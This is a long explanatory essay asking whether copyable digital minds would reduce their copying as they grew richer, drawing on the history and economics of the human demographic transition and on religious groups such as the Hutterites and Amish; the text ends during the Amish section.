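# Would copyable minds undergo a demographic transition?

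## What a demographic transition is, and what it would mean for minds that can be copied

The demographic transition is the lasting fall from high death and birth rates to low ones that has accompanied economic development. Every country has gone through at least part of it. Later in the transition, people had fewer children than their grandparents, even though they were richer and could have fed more. A copyable mind runs as software, so anyone with suitable hardware can duplicate it, including its memories, skills and values. If such minds could decide for themselves how often to copy, they would face a choice somewhat like the one parents face. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have asked whether wealth would lead these minds to the same restraint. The answer affects how many such minds there would be and how well each could live.

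### The human pattern

Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* divides the human transition into five stages. In stage one, births and deaths are both high and roughly cancel out, so the population hardly grows, as was the case for most of history. In stage two, health improves and death rates fall, but parents go on having as many children as before. The population grows fast, and large families of surviving children become common. In stage three, births begin to fall and growth slows. By stage four, births have fallen to about the level of deaths, and rapid growth has ended. Stage five is uncertain because only a few societies have reached a very high level of development, and nobody knows yet whether their birth rates will recover or stay too low to keep the population steady.

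The growth comes entirely from the delay. Had births and deaths fallen in lockstep, populations would have stayed about the same size throughout.

The sequence is unusually clear in Sweden because the government has counted births and deaths since 1749. The death rate began to fall around 1800, but the birth rate stayed at its old level until the 1860s.

| Year | Population (millions) | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Total fertility rate |
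|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 2.3 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 4.1 |
| 1830 | 2.9 | 32.8 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| 1860 | 3.9 | 34.5 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
| 1900 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 16.8 | 4.0 |
| 1930 | 6.1 | 15.4 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

The rates vary from year to year (in 1809, during a war with Russia, the death rate reached 40 per thousand), but the trend is clear. In 1860 births exceeded deaths by 17 per thousand, a rate that would double a population in about 41 years. By 2024 the gap was less than one per thousand.

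The last column gives the total fertility rate for a given year, which is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and, at each age, had children at that year's rate for women of that age. No actual woman does this, because the rates change as she gets older. Demographers use the measure because, unlike births per thousand people, it doesn't depend heavily on how much of the population is young women.

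The replacement rate is the fertility at which a population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. Where few children die, it is about 2.1 children per woman. It is a little above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. The rate is much higher where many children die. Before 1800, according to Our World in Data, more than a fifth of Swedish babies died before their first birthday, and another fifth of the survivors died before their tenth. At most 64 of every hundred children therefore lived to ten, so a woman needed more than three births, on average, for two children to reach that age. A fertility of four or five, which would bring rapid growth today, produced only slow growth then.

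A population can keep growing long after its fertility falls below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. Sweden's fertility has been below that level in nearly every year since 1968. Yet Statistics Sweden's *Swedens population 2025* (2026) reports that the population rose by 17,800 in 2025, partly through immigration and partly because births exceeded deaths. The 97,500 births were nonetheless the fewest in 23 years. The number of births depends on how many women are of childbearing age as well as on how many children each has, and earlier generations and immigration have kept the number of these women up.

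A Malthusian state, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote around 1800, is one in which population has grown until typical income is only just enough to sustain it. When people have more than they need, more of their children survive and become extra workers on the same land, so income per head falls until the surplus is gone. Better farming then leads to more people, who are about as poor as before. Because the definition depends on income, a Malthusian population can be large, and can even be growing, provided that its resources grow no faster than it does. Countries that have completed the demographic transition escaped this state because their people used most of the gains from growth for something other than larger families.

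### Copying a mind

The economist Robin Hanson described one kind of copyable mind in an essay for the magazine Extropy (1994). He supposed that scientists would learn to model the small parts of a brain, such as cells and synapses, before they understood how the whole brain produces thought. They could then record every part of a particular brain, along with its state and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the model of each part were good enough, the whole would respond to the world as the original brain had. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works. A mind made this way is called an upload, or an "em" in Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*.

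Uploads are still hypothetical, and they are not the only minds that could be copied, since an artificial intelligence designed from scratch would be copyable too. Much of the discussion has been about uploads because they would begin with human motives, and there is a long record of the choices humans make about reproduction. Some people doubt that an upload would feel anything. Hanson replied that it would at least act as if it did, which is enough for counting minds and predicting their choices.

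To copy an upload, someone reads the state of its brain and writes it into new hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical for an instant, then diverge as they have different experiences.

Hanson thought an upload considering a copy would be "much like a parent considering making a child". It would weigh what the copy would cost, how the copy would live, and how much it wanted another being like itself in the world. But the copy would be an adult with its original's profession, able to start work the same day, with no upbringing to pay for and no schooling. It would also resemble its original far more closely than a child resembles a parent. It would start out with all of its original's opinions, including its opinion about copying, whereas a child mixes the genes of two people and grows up among friends, teachers and strangers who may hold other views about family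 size.

Copyable minds could also reproduce much faster than humans. A human pregnancy takes nine months, and the child then needs about twenty years before it can support anyone. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly, quickly and easily once the hardware exists, and that builders can keep adding hardware as long as its output covers its cost. Population changes that would take humans several centuries might then take a fraction of one human lifetime.

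Hardware limits the copying of minds, so copying combines two kinds of growth. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a paper that treats robots as a population, distinguishes replicative growth, in which existing members produce new ones, from direct production, in which factories do. The human population grows by replication, while the population of humanoid robots currently grows by direct production. Copying a mind requires both an existing mind as the template and a factory to supply the machine.

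The natural counterpart of fertility is the copying rate, the number of lasting copies a mind makes per unit of time. The rate leaves out temporary copies, which might be common and would be made for one task and then ended, merged or retired. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* imagines digital people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem and keep only the most successful version. In *The Age of Em*, most ems are temporary copies. If temporary copies counted, a mind that made a hundred helpers every morning and had none left by evening would have an enormous birth rate without adding anyone to the population. Shulman and Bostrom leave open, in a footnote, the philosophical question of whether a lasting copy is a new person or the same person running twice. We can count lasting copies without answering it, because either way there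 is one more mind running and one more mind's worth of hardware to pay for.

The replacement rate changes as well. A mind copies alone, so it needs to make only one lasting copy to replace itself. It could also exist for a very long time, since uploads would not age as bodies do, and Hanson expected them to keep backups that could be restored after an accident. Among minds that never end, any positive copying rate means growth. Even one copy per mind per century would double the population in about seventy years. But Shulman and Bostrom suggest that economic pressure could lead to outdated minds being frequently erased in favour of newer ones on the same machines, in which case a great deal of copying would only replace the erased minds. A copying rate is therefore high or low only relative to the rate at which minds end.

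Long-lived copyable minds would therefore skip the first half of the human transition, the long fall in deaths. They would start near stage two, with few deaths and a large capacity to reproduce. It is unclear whether anything like stage three would follow.

### Three questions in one

Hanson raised that doubt in the 1994 essay. He argued that an upload population could grow faster than its total wealth, which would make each upload poorer. Growth might stop when incomes fell to subsistence, the least an upload could live on. It might also stop because hardly any capable upload thought copies worth making at the wages then on offer. Hanson thought such values would limit growth if they stayed fixed, but he expected selection among copies to change them.

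Others have studied the same dynamics. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explored scenarios in which unchecked evolution gradually eliminates everything people care about, and considered a globally coordinated policy as the remedy. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) looked at how evolutionary pressure would shape the way copies of the same mind deal with each other. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) added the consequences for welfare payments and voting, both of which assume that the number of claimants or voters cannot suddenly multiply. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, lists ease of replication and an internal drive to replicate as separate reasons why the population might grow quickly. They are separate because a mind may be able to copy itself without wanting to.

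"Would copyable minds undergo a demographic transition?" can mean at least three things:

- Would a typical wealthy mind choose to make few copies?
- Would the average copying rate of the whole population fall as wealth rose?
- If the rate did fall, would it stay low?

In human history, when people have typically chosen to have fewer children, the fertility of the whole population has mostly fallen too, and stayed low. Typical Swedes chose smaller families, Sweden's fertility fell, and it has remained low for decades, though decades are a short time when a generation takes about thirty years. These changes need not happen together among copyable minds, as a very small example shows.

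Suppose there are ten minds, all wealthy and getting wealthier. Nine are restrained copiers, which make few or no lasting copies even when they could afford to. In this example, they make none. The tenth is a willing copier, which makes a lasting copy whenever the copy could earn enough to cover its own costs. It copies itself once a month, and so does each of its copies. No mind ever ends, and for now there is enough hardware for all of them.

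| Month | Restrained copiers | Willing copiers | Average copies per mind per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 9 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 9 | 64 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 9 | 4,096 | 0.998 |

At the start, the typical wealthy mind makes no copies, so the answer to the question about choice is yes. The answer to the question about the average is no, because the copying rate rises almost tenfold in a year during which everyone gets richer. No mind changes its preferences in that time. The nine still make no copies in month twelve, but the rate rises because willing copiers become a larger share of the population. From month four onwards they are the majority, so the typical mind is now a willing copier.

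The question about lasting can also have a different answer from the other two. If all ten minds had instead copied themselves every month while they were poor, and nine had stopped when they became rich, the average rate would have dropped at once from 1.00 to 0.10. Anyone keeping records that month would have reported a steep demographic transition, but four months later the rate would have been back up to 0.64.

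These results depend on the assumption that copies share their original's attitude to copying. Suppose instead that the tenth mind keeps copying itself every month, but each copy loses interest in copying and makes none. After a year there are 22 minds instead of 4,105, only one is still copying, and the average copying rate has fallen from 0.10 to about 0.05. The rate keeps falling as long as this pattern holds.

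The example also leaves out scarcity. Monthly doubling would turn one willing copier into more than eight billion in 33 months, and machines or energy might run out long before then. The copying rate would then drop, perhaps to nearly zero, without any mind choosing to copy less. That would be a Malthusian state, in which poverty limits copying, whereas in the demographic transition births fell while people grew richer. Telling the two apart would require data on incomes as well as the copying rate.

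## Europe and East Asia: why births fell as people grew richer

Births fell in the same centuries that people grew richer, but much else changed too. Fewer children died, schools spread, more women earned wages, governments began to pay pensions, and religion lost much of its influence. Any of these changes might have led people to want smaller families. A society of copyable minds could grow rich without them, so whether it would see the same decline depends on which changes caused it.

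### France, the rest of Europe, South Korea

Births began to fall first in France. Many histories date the start of the decline to the late 1700s, but *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, 2025) puts it in the middle of that century, about a hundred years before the rest of Europe. France was then a poor farming country. Modern economic growth had not begun and child deaths had not fallen, so neither wealth nor better health can have started the decline.

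In most of Europe, births began to fall from about 1870. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) date the start and end of each country's decline by fitting its birth rate with a high plateau, a straight downward slope, and a low plateau. By this method, the British decline ran from 1884 to 1939 and the Danish one from 1886 to 1983. Later declines were much faster. Those that began before 1870 took more than 150 years on average, compared with about 35 years for those that began between 1960 and 1990, although the later average leaves out slow declines that have not finished.

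South Korea went through the whole change within one lifetime. In 1960 it was a poor country with about six births per woman. Its fertility dropped below the replacement rate in the early 1980s, as the country industrialised, and kept falling. It reached its low of 0.72 births per woman in 2023, the lowest rate in the world, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026).

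The rate has since risen, to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025. Births in 2025 were the highest since 2021, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The official rate for the third quarter of 2026 is 0.9. Births in the first nine months of that year were up 14.3 per cent, the fastest rise for that period since records began in 1981, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) gives a rate of 0.95 for September alone. Deaths still outnumbered births that month by 4,705.

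It is too early to tell whether the rise will last. Researchers at KIHASA, a South Korean institute for health and welfare research, point to a growing number of women aged 30 to 34 and a possible catch-up in weddings and births that couples put off during the pandemic. Having more women in their early thirties raises the number of births but hardly affects the total fertility rate, which is based on births per woman at each age. A catch-up would raise both temporarily. Marriages in September 2026 were 11.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, which could be an early sign that births will fall again, since few unmarried women in South Korea have children.

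The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. *Human Extinction* (2025) also cites estimates of 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. The global replacement rate is about 2.2, a little higher than in rich countries. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude that fertility has probably already fallen below that rate. The UN's central projection puts this two decades away, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). Many countries' birth records are too incomplete to show whether fertility is already below replacement.

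### Income as a predictor

At any given date, people in richer countries have fewer children. Gobbi and colleagues calculate that differences in income per head accounted for about 60 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries in 2010.

But when each country is followed over time, those whose incomes grew most did not reliably have the largest falls in fertility, as they should have if wealth drove fertility down. Between 1960 and 2010, income growth accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how far fertility fell, and gains in schooling for about 1 per cent. Much of Asia and Latin America had larger falls than their gains in income and schooling would predict, and most of sub-Saharan Africa had smaller ones. Nigeria is richer than Ethiopia, yet its fertility has fallen more slowly. China's fertility fell to the level of its East Asian neighbours long before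 its income caught up with theirs.

Births may once have begun to fall at around a certain level of income. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner group countries by when their births began to fall. In every group before 1990, income per person at the start of the decline averaged between about $1,800 and $2,900, in 2011 dollars. But incomes differed enormously within each group from 1960 onwards, and the countries that started after 1990 averaged only about $1,400.

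### Fewer children dying

Demographers long considered the fall in child deaths the main reason births fell. Parents who lose a child may have another to replace them, and parents who fear losing a child may have extra children in advance. Both reasons for having more children weaken when most children survive. Deaths fell before births in most countries, which fits this explanation, but France was an exception.

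A bigger difficulty is that the effect is small. Herzer, Strulik and Vollmer (2012), whose estimate Gobbi and colleagues report, used twentieth-century data from many countries and found that a 1 per cent fall in child mortality lowered fertility by only 0.14 per cent in the long run. If that ratio held throughout, a 90 per cent fall in child mortality would lower fertility from 5.0 to about 3.6.

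Even in principle, lower child mortality could explain only part of the fall in births. A Swedish woman around 1800 had about four children, of whom two or three lived to the age of ten. Parents who wanted to keep that number of living children would have cut their births to two or three once nearly all of them survived. Lower mortality can therefore help explain a fall to that level, but not the further fall to Sweden's current rate of 1.4 births per woman.

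### What a child costs

Economists began by asking why the rich do not have more children, since people usually buy more of what they like as they get richer, and most parents like children.

Gary Becker and Gregg Lewis argued in 1973 that parents choose how much to spend on each child as well as how many to have. Total spending is the number of children multiplied by the spending on each, so when parents decide to spend more per child, another child becomes more expensive. A family with an income of $20,000 that spends a quarter of it on children, at $1,000 each, can have five. A family with an income of $100,000 that also spends a quarter of it on children, but at $12,500 each, can have only two.

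Oded Galor and David Weil proposed in 2000 that spending per child rose faster than income because of technology. As production became more complicated, employers paid more for educated workers, and schooling became a better investment. In the early stages of growth, extra income mostly went into extra children, much as Malthus had thought. Later the return to schooling rose enough to outweigh this effect. On their theory, parents would have fewer children because education pays, and would be richer for the same reason.

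Sascha Becker, Cinnirella and Woessmann studied a large increase in school enrolment in Prussia in the mid-nineteenth century, and Bleakley and Lange studied a rise in the return to schooling in the United States in the 1910s. In both cases fertility fell by about 20 per cent. The effect is much weaker in some other places. Free primary education in sub-Saharan Africa in recent decades lowered fertility by about 4 per cent, or a tenth of a child. The trade-off between the number of children and their schooling is real, but a 20 per cent fall would only reduce fertility from five children per woman to four.

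A child also takes up time, and until recently almost all of that time was the mother's. A woman who gives up a year of work loses a year's pay, so each rise in women's wages makes children more expensive. Men's wages do not have this effect where fathers do little of the care. When a mother grows richer through higher pay, she has more money to spend on children, but she also gives up more pay for each hour she spends with them instead of working. A gift of the same amount would give her more money without making her time with them more expensive.

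In Caucutt, Guner and Knowles's model of American women's working lives, a 12 per cent rise in women's wages between 1980 and 1992 lowered fertility by 0.15 children. Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi made a more direct comparison, using American states that gave women new legal and economic rights before their neighbours did in the late nineteenth century. Fertility in counties just inside those states fell by about 0.2 children, or 7 per cent, relative to counties just across the border.

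The cost of mothers' time depends on who else can look after children. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues argued in a 2023 review, *The Economics of Fertility*, that the old pattern no longer holds in rich countries. Those where more women work now tend to have more births, and the gap in births between richer and poorer families has narrowed or even reversed. They argue that women have more children where they can combine motherhood with a career, which depends on childcare, how much fathers do, flexible jobs and attitudes to working mothers. The economist Claudia Goldin has applied similar reasoning to East Asia, where women's careers improved quickly but they kept doing most of the housework.

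### What a child brings in

On a farm without machines, a ten-year-old can earn part of their keep, and in a country without pensions, parents rely on their grown children for support in old age. The demographer John Caldwell made this support from children central to his theory of fertility decline in the 1970s. He argued that a large family makes economic sense where wealth flows on balance from children to parents. Once wealth flows the other way, as it does when children spend their youth in school and then keep their wages, it makes economic sense to have very few children, and only affection and custom lead people to have any. Caldwell thought that new ideas about the family, which came with mass schooling, reversed the flow, and that they could do so before a country industrialised.

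There is good evidence that parents respond to both kinds of return. In the United States in the 1890s, an insect pest ruined crops and pushed some farming households into manufacturing. Ager, Herz and Brueckner found that these households had about 0.25 fewer children than those that stayed on the land. Fertility fell by more, between 1 and 1.3 children, when Namibia extended old-age pensions in the 1990s and when Brazil raised rural pensions to the urban level in 1991. These are among the largest effects in the literature that Gobbi and colleagues review.

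The pension explanation also fits the European dates fairly well, because much of Western Europe introduced social insurance in the late nineteenth century, when births were falling. But in France and the United States, births fell before such schemes existed. And once a country has pensions for everyone, they can explain little of any further fall. For example, South Korea's drop from 1.2 children per woman to 0.7 after 2010 did not happen because parents had stopped relying on their children's wages.

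### Contraception

Western birth rates began to fall before modern contraception was available. French couples in the eighteenth century and British couples in the 1880s limited births through withdrawal, abstinence and late marriage, which were enough to halve a country's birth rate.

Experiments in poorer countries support this. When researchers in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Zambia removed financial barriers to contraception for randomly chosen groups, births hardly changed, apparently because most of the women were already having about as many children as they wanted. Whole family-planning programmes have had larger effects. Miller and Babiarz reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found reductions in births of 5 to 35 per cent, with the largest where the programme also improved child health and campaigned hard for smaller families. Such campaigns work partly by changing how many children people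 want, so we cannot attribute the whole reduction to contraceptives. Good contraceptives make it much easier for people to have exactly the number of children they intend, which becomes important once they intend to have one or none.

### Religion, neighbours and television

If parents already knew how to limit births, perhaps births fell because they came to think it acceptable. This idea owes much to the Princeton European Fertility Project, which Ansley Coale and colleagues began in the 1960s. They assembled birth and marriage records for hundreds of European provinces but found no consistent economic conditions under which births began to fall. The decline began within a few decades in rich and poor provinces, industrial and rural, and neighbouring provinces that shared a language or culture tended to start together. John Brown and Timothy Guinnane later objected that a province is too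 large a unit, because averaging city and farming families hides economic differences that might matter.

Later studies have used finer data, and many support the Princeton view. In France, the most secular areas began their decline up to a century before the most religious ones, and women there ended up with about one child fewer, according to work by Murphy and by Blanc. This large effect comes from the one country where the economic theories fail outright. After the Revolution, French law also required parents to divide their property equally among their children, so each additional heir meant smaller shares of the family farm. Gay, Gobbi and Goñi estimate that this change reduced family size by another half a child.

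Internal migrants carried the habit of limiting births from Paris to the French provinces, and the rest of Europe adopted it roughly in order of cultural closeness to France. In Britain, Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant published a book in 1877 that defended the right to choose one's family size and explained how to do so, expecting to be arrested. Their trial gave the subject enormous publicity. Beach and Hanlon found that births then fell sharply in Britain and also among people of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa. These populations lived in very different economies but were connected by what they read and whom they wrote to.

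In the 1970s, China's government restricted births among the Han majority but exempted ethnic minorities. Rossi and Xiao found that minorities who were culturally close to the Han still cut their fertility by about 0.3 children. They seem to have been following their neighbours, since the restrictions didn't apply to them.

Brazilian television is the best-known example. The Globo network expanded across Brazil area by area, and its evening soap operas were full of attractive, prosperous women with one child or none. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) compared areas that received the signal with areas that did not yet, and found that births fell by about 5 per cent where it arrived. Such results can be fragile. Kearney and Levine estimated in 2015 that an American reality show about teenage mothers reduced teenage births by 4.3 per cent, but Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner later argued that the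 comparison behind the estimate was flawed.

Fernández-Villaverde and Guner tried to predict the year in which births would begin to fall in each country across the world. A model using only income did badly. It improved a great deal when they added the number of countries where the decline had already started, and again when they gave separate weight to countries that were close in both distance and language. Closeness in only one of these made no clear difference. The improvement from counting earlier starters is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because anything that spread over the same period, such as medicine or schooling, would also produce it. The finding about close neighbours is harder to explain without some kind of imitation, though neighbours also share trade, migrants and government policies.

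### Rivalry over schooling, and fewer couples

Most of these causes concern the fall from five or six children per woman to two. Something else seems to have taken South Korea from two to less than one. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde used American figures to make a similar point in an interview with Derek Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. In 2000, American women already had contraception, office jobs and considerable independence, and fertility was about 1.9. It is now about 1.57, and none of those things has changed nearly enough to account for the drop.

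Competition over education may be one reason births fell. South Korean parents spend heavily on private tutoring to get their children into good universities. Top universities have limited places, so when one family spends more, others must do the same to keep their children's chances from falling. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) built a model of Korean families in which parents care how their child's education compares with that of other children. Without that comparison, fertility in the model would be 28 per cent higher. The same increase would raise South Korea's 2025 rate from 0.8 to about 1.0 children per woman, still only about half the replacement rate.

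Births also fell because fewer people form couples. In much of East Asia births outside marriage are rare, so a woman who doesn't marry will probably have no children. Women there now have as much education as men or more, but they still seldom marry men with less schooling than they have, which makes matches harder to find. Rossi and Xiao estimate that the growth of the educated population explains half of the fall in China's marriage rate, partly because of this difficulty in matching.

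Many people may simply not want children. In a 2025 review, *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine followed generations of women through their lives and found that childlessness was rising at every age. They argue that short-term changes in incomes or prices cannot explain such a widespread fall in births, and that adults now give parenthood a lower priority. In a survey that Thompson cites, the share of young Chinese women with no desire for children rose from about 5 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2023. Part of that rise probably reflects how people answer surveys, but even half of it would be remarkable.

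"Shifting priorities" is closer to a description than an explanation, since it leaves open why the priorities shifted. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick acknowledge that they arrive at norms mostly by ruling out other causes. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it. They conjecture that life built around large organisations and formal credentials makes it harder to raise a third child and easier to have none. They add that because people have children in whole numbers, a modest change in preferences has a large effect. If half of all women have one child fewer than they otherwise would, fertility falls from 1.8 to 1.3.

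### How the causes combine

Gobbi and colleagues combine most of these factors in a small model. A household gets a benefit of *n* from having *n* children and bears a cost of (*c*/2)*n*², where *c* reflects school fees, lost wages, the loss of a child's labour on the farm and anything else that makes children expensive. The net benefit is greatest at *n* = 1/*c*, where one more child would add as much cost as benefit. As the economy develops, *c* rises and the preferred number of children falls.

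Households cannot always have the number of children they prefer, because custom, law and health set a practical minimum and maximum. A two-child family is barely possible where daughters marry at sixteen and neighbours disapprove of birth control, as is a five-child family where people marry at thirty-five or not at all. If 1/*c* lies outside the limits, the household has the number of children at the nearest limit, and small changes in cost make no difference. The table applies this rule to limits chosen for illustration.

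| Setting | Lowest and highest number | Children when *c* = 0.2 | Children when *c* = 0.4 | Children when *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa today | 5 and 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Historical Europe | 4 and 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Europe today | 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| East Asia today | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model whose limits can be set freely will fit almost any history, so it is more useful to test a prediction that could fail. This model predicts that economic and health progress will lower fertility mainly in countries whose family customs already permit small families. Between two decades about thirty years apart, changes in income, schooling and mortality accounted for over 80 per cent of the variation in how far fertility fell among countries with a tradition of monogamy. They accounted for less than 25 per cent among countries with a tradition of polygamy, which goes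 with early marriage for women and rewards large families.

This partly supports the classic theories, which did poorly when all countries were analysed together, but it gives less support to income in particular. Among the monogamous countries, changes in child and maternal mortality alone accounted for 73 per cent of the variation, against 44 per cent for income and schooling. The health measures may reflect something broader, such as clinics that also offer contraception, and the paper does not present any of this as proof of cause and effect.

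### Whether births recover in the richest countries

For a while, it seemed that growing wealth might eventually raise birth rates again. In a 2009 *Nature* article, Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari compared fertility with the Human Development Index, a UN measure from 0 to 1 that combines income, schooling and length of life. Fertility fell as the index rose to about 0.86, then tended to rise again. The Nordic countries, the United States and France followed this pattern, but Japan and South Korea were exceptions even then.

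Much of the rise in the 2000s came from a change in when women had children. European women had been having children later and later in the 1990s, and this delay then slowed. A delay lowers the total fertility rate even if women have as many children as before. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, and the average age at birth goes up by a tenth of a year each year. Ten calendar years then contain only nine years' worth of births, so the total fertility rate is 1.8. When the delay stops, the rate goes back to 2.0, although every woman still has two children. The claim was attractive because it also offered a plausible reason for the rise, which was that very developed countries make it easier to combine work with children.

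What happened next went against the claim. These are the total fertility rates that Fernández-Villaverde and Guner give for some of the countries concerned:

| Country | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.02 | 1.64 |
| Sweden | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Norway | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.28 |
| China | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | 1.23 | 0.72 |

All the European countries in the table remained highly developed, and the Nordic ones had some of the most generous parental leave and childcare anywhere. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examines 55 countries and territories whose fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, fertility later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, which would have seemed to confirm the theory at the time. In 32 of those 40, it has since fallen below 1.5 again.

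The evidence that development by itself brings births back no longer holds, though a recovery could still come later or for other reasons. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small one as women stop postponing births, after which they expect fertility to stay near 1.5 children per woman in northern Europe and near 1 in East Asia. The recent rise in South Korea is consistent with that forecast so far.

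### What money does on its own

None of the comparisons so far separates wealth from the things that come with it. Doing so requires studying people who became richer while their wages, schooling and surroundings stayed the same.

Lotteries come close to an experiment on wealth. Among people who buy tickets, chance decides who wins and how much, so later differences between large winners and other players must be due to the money. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, followed lottery players in Sweden. Men who won were more likely to marry and had more children. For women, the only clear effect was a higher risk of divorce in the short run. These results do not rule out a small effect on women's fertility in either direction, but neither men nor women showed the fall in births we would expect if wealth alone lowered fertility.

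House prices provide a second test, because a rise makes owners richer without changing what an hour of their time is worth. Michael Lovenheim and Kevin Mumford (2013) found that when an American family's home gained $100,000 in value, the chance that the family had a baby rose by 16 to 18 per cent, while renters in the same markets showed little change. Lisa Dettling and Melissa Kearney (2014) compared American cities and found that a $10,000 rise in local house prices increased births among owners by about 5 per cent. It reduced births by 2.4 per cent among non-owners, for whom higher prices only make a family home more expensive.

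In a third case, wages rose almost entirely for men. When world energy prices shot up in the 1970s, coal mining boomed in the Appalachian mountains of the eastern United States, and the pay of miners, nearly all of them men, rose sharply. Dan Black and colleagues (2013) compared this region with similar places that had no coal and found that births rose with men's incomes. Booms and slumps across the American economy have had similar effects. In a model by Jones and Schoonbroodt, the slump of the 1930s lowered fertility by about 0.25 children and the boom around 1950 raised it by 0.6.

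When people get more money and little else changes, they have slightly more children or about the same number. Economists had expected this, and it is strong evidence against the idea that wealth itself makes people want fewer children.

These studies cannot show what several generations of shared wealth would do, because a lottery winner gets rich alone, among neighbours who are no richer than before and whose ideas about family size have not changed. If everyone in Seoul won the same prize, tutors would charge more, competition for university places would be as fierce as ever, and in a generation or two people might have quite different ideas about how to live. One study of longer-lasting money found that in parts of Burkina Faso, decades of payments from relatives working abroad lowered fertility by about half a child. But Dupas and colleagues trace this to families who no longer depended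 on subsistence farming and so no longer needed their children's labour.

The best-supported explanations are that births fall when schooling raises earnings, mothers can earn, pensions replace support from children, or people see others living well with small families. For each of these, researchers have found a setting in which that one thing changed and fertility moved by between a tenth of a child and more than one child. Falling child mortality probably contributed less than demographers once thought, and contraception mostly helped people act on wishes they already had. The causes of the latest fall, from two children towards one, are much less certain, and the case that changed norms explain it rests largely on the failure of other explanations.

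Economic growth tends to bring all of these changes, which is why rich countries have low fertility. But growth is not necessary, as eighteenth-century France showed, and some groups in rich countries have hardly been affected by the changes, such as the small religious groups that still have large families. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility has recently fallen mainly in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. They expect better-off people to have larger families than poorer people from now on. If wealth itself lowered births, we should see the opposite pattern.

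## Hutterites, Amish and Haredim: small groups that kept large families

In the example of ten minds, one willing copier and its copies became the majority within four months because every copy kept copying. The nearest human test comes from religious groups that kept large families while their neighbours' families shrank. Three of these groups have good records: the Hutterites and the Amish in North America, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, in Israel.

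Whether such a group outgrows its neighbours depends on its fertility and its retention, the share of children who keep the group's reproductive habits. Researchers usually measure the share who remain members as adults instead, but people can stay in a group and still have smaller families than their parents did.

### Hutterites

The Hutterites are Christians who own almost everything in common and live in farming colonies. Nearly all of them, 1,265 people, moved from the Russian Empire to the American prairies in the 1870s. Only 443 chose to live in colonies. The other 822 took family farms, and by the mid-twentieth century their descendants had almost completely merged into Mennonite churches and mainstream society. The colonies grew to about 31,500 people by 1990. The first detailed census counted 58,392 people in 544 colonies in 2024, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents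 growth of Hutterite population, colonies*.

For decades the Hutterites had some of the largest families ever recorded. They opposed birth control and kept careful family records, so demographers used them as the standard case of "natural fertility", the fertility of couples who do nothing to limit births. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* gives an average of about ten children for married women born up to the early 1900s.

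Hutterite fertility began to fall in the 1960s and had reached 4.8 births per woman by 1990, according to a 2010 book by Rod Janzen and Max Stanton quoted in Anabaptist World. Later marriage was part of the reason, but births also fell within marriage. *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, which covers one of the three main branches, found that births to married women of a given age began to fall with women born after 1930, especially at ages 30 to 39. Couples had probably begun to stop having children once they had as many as they wanted.

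Steven Nolt, who directs the centre that carried out the census, suggests that housing may keep families small. Colonies now build to a fairly standard plan, and a Hutterite couple cannot simply add a room as an Amish couple can. This might help explain why families are small today, but not why the decline began in the 1960s, because the standard plan dates only from recent decades. Expansion is also expensive. A colony starts planning to split when it nears 150 people, and by 2008 the land and buildings for a new one could cost 20 million Canadian dollars.

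### Amish

The Amish are a related Christian group who farm or run small businesses, travel by horse and buggy, and restrict telephones and other technology that would bring them into closer contact with outsiders. They numbered about 5,000 in 1920. The Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies' *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their population at 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 per cent from 2017. Almost all of this growth came from births, since very few outsiders join.

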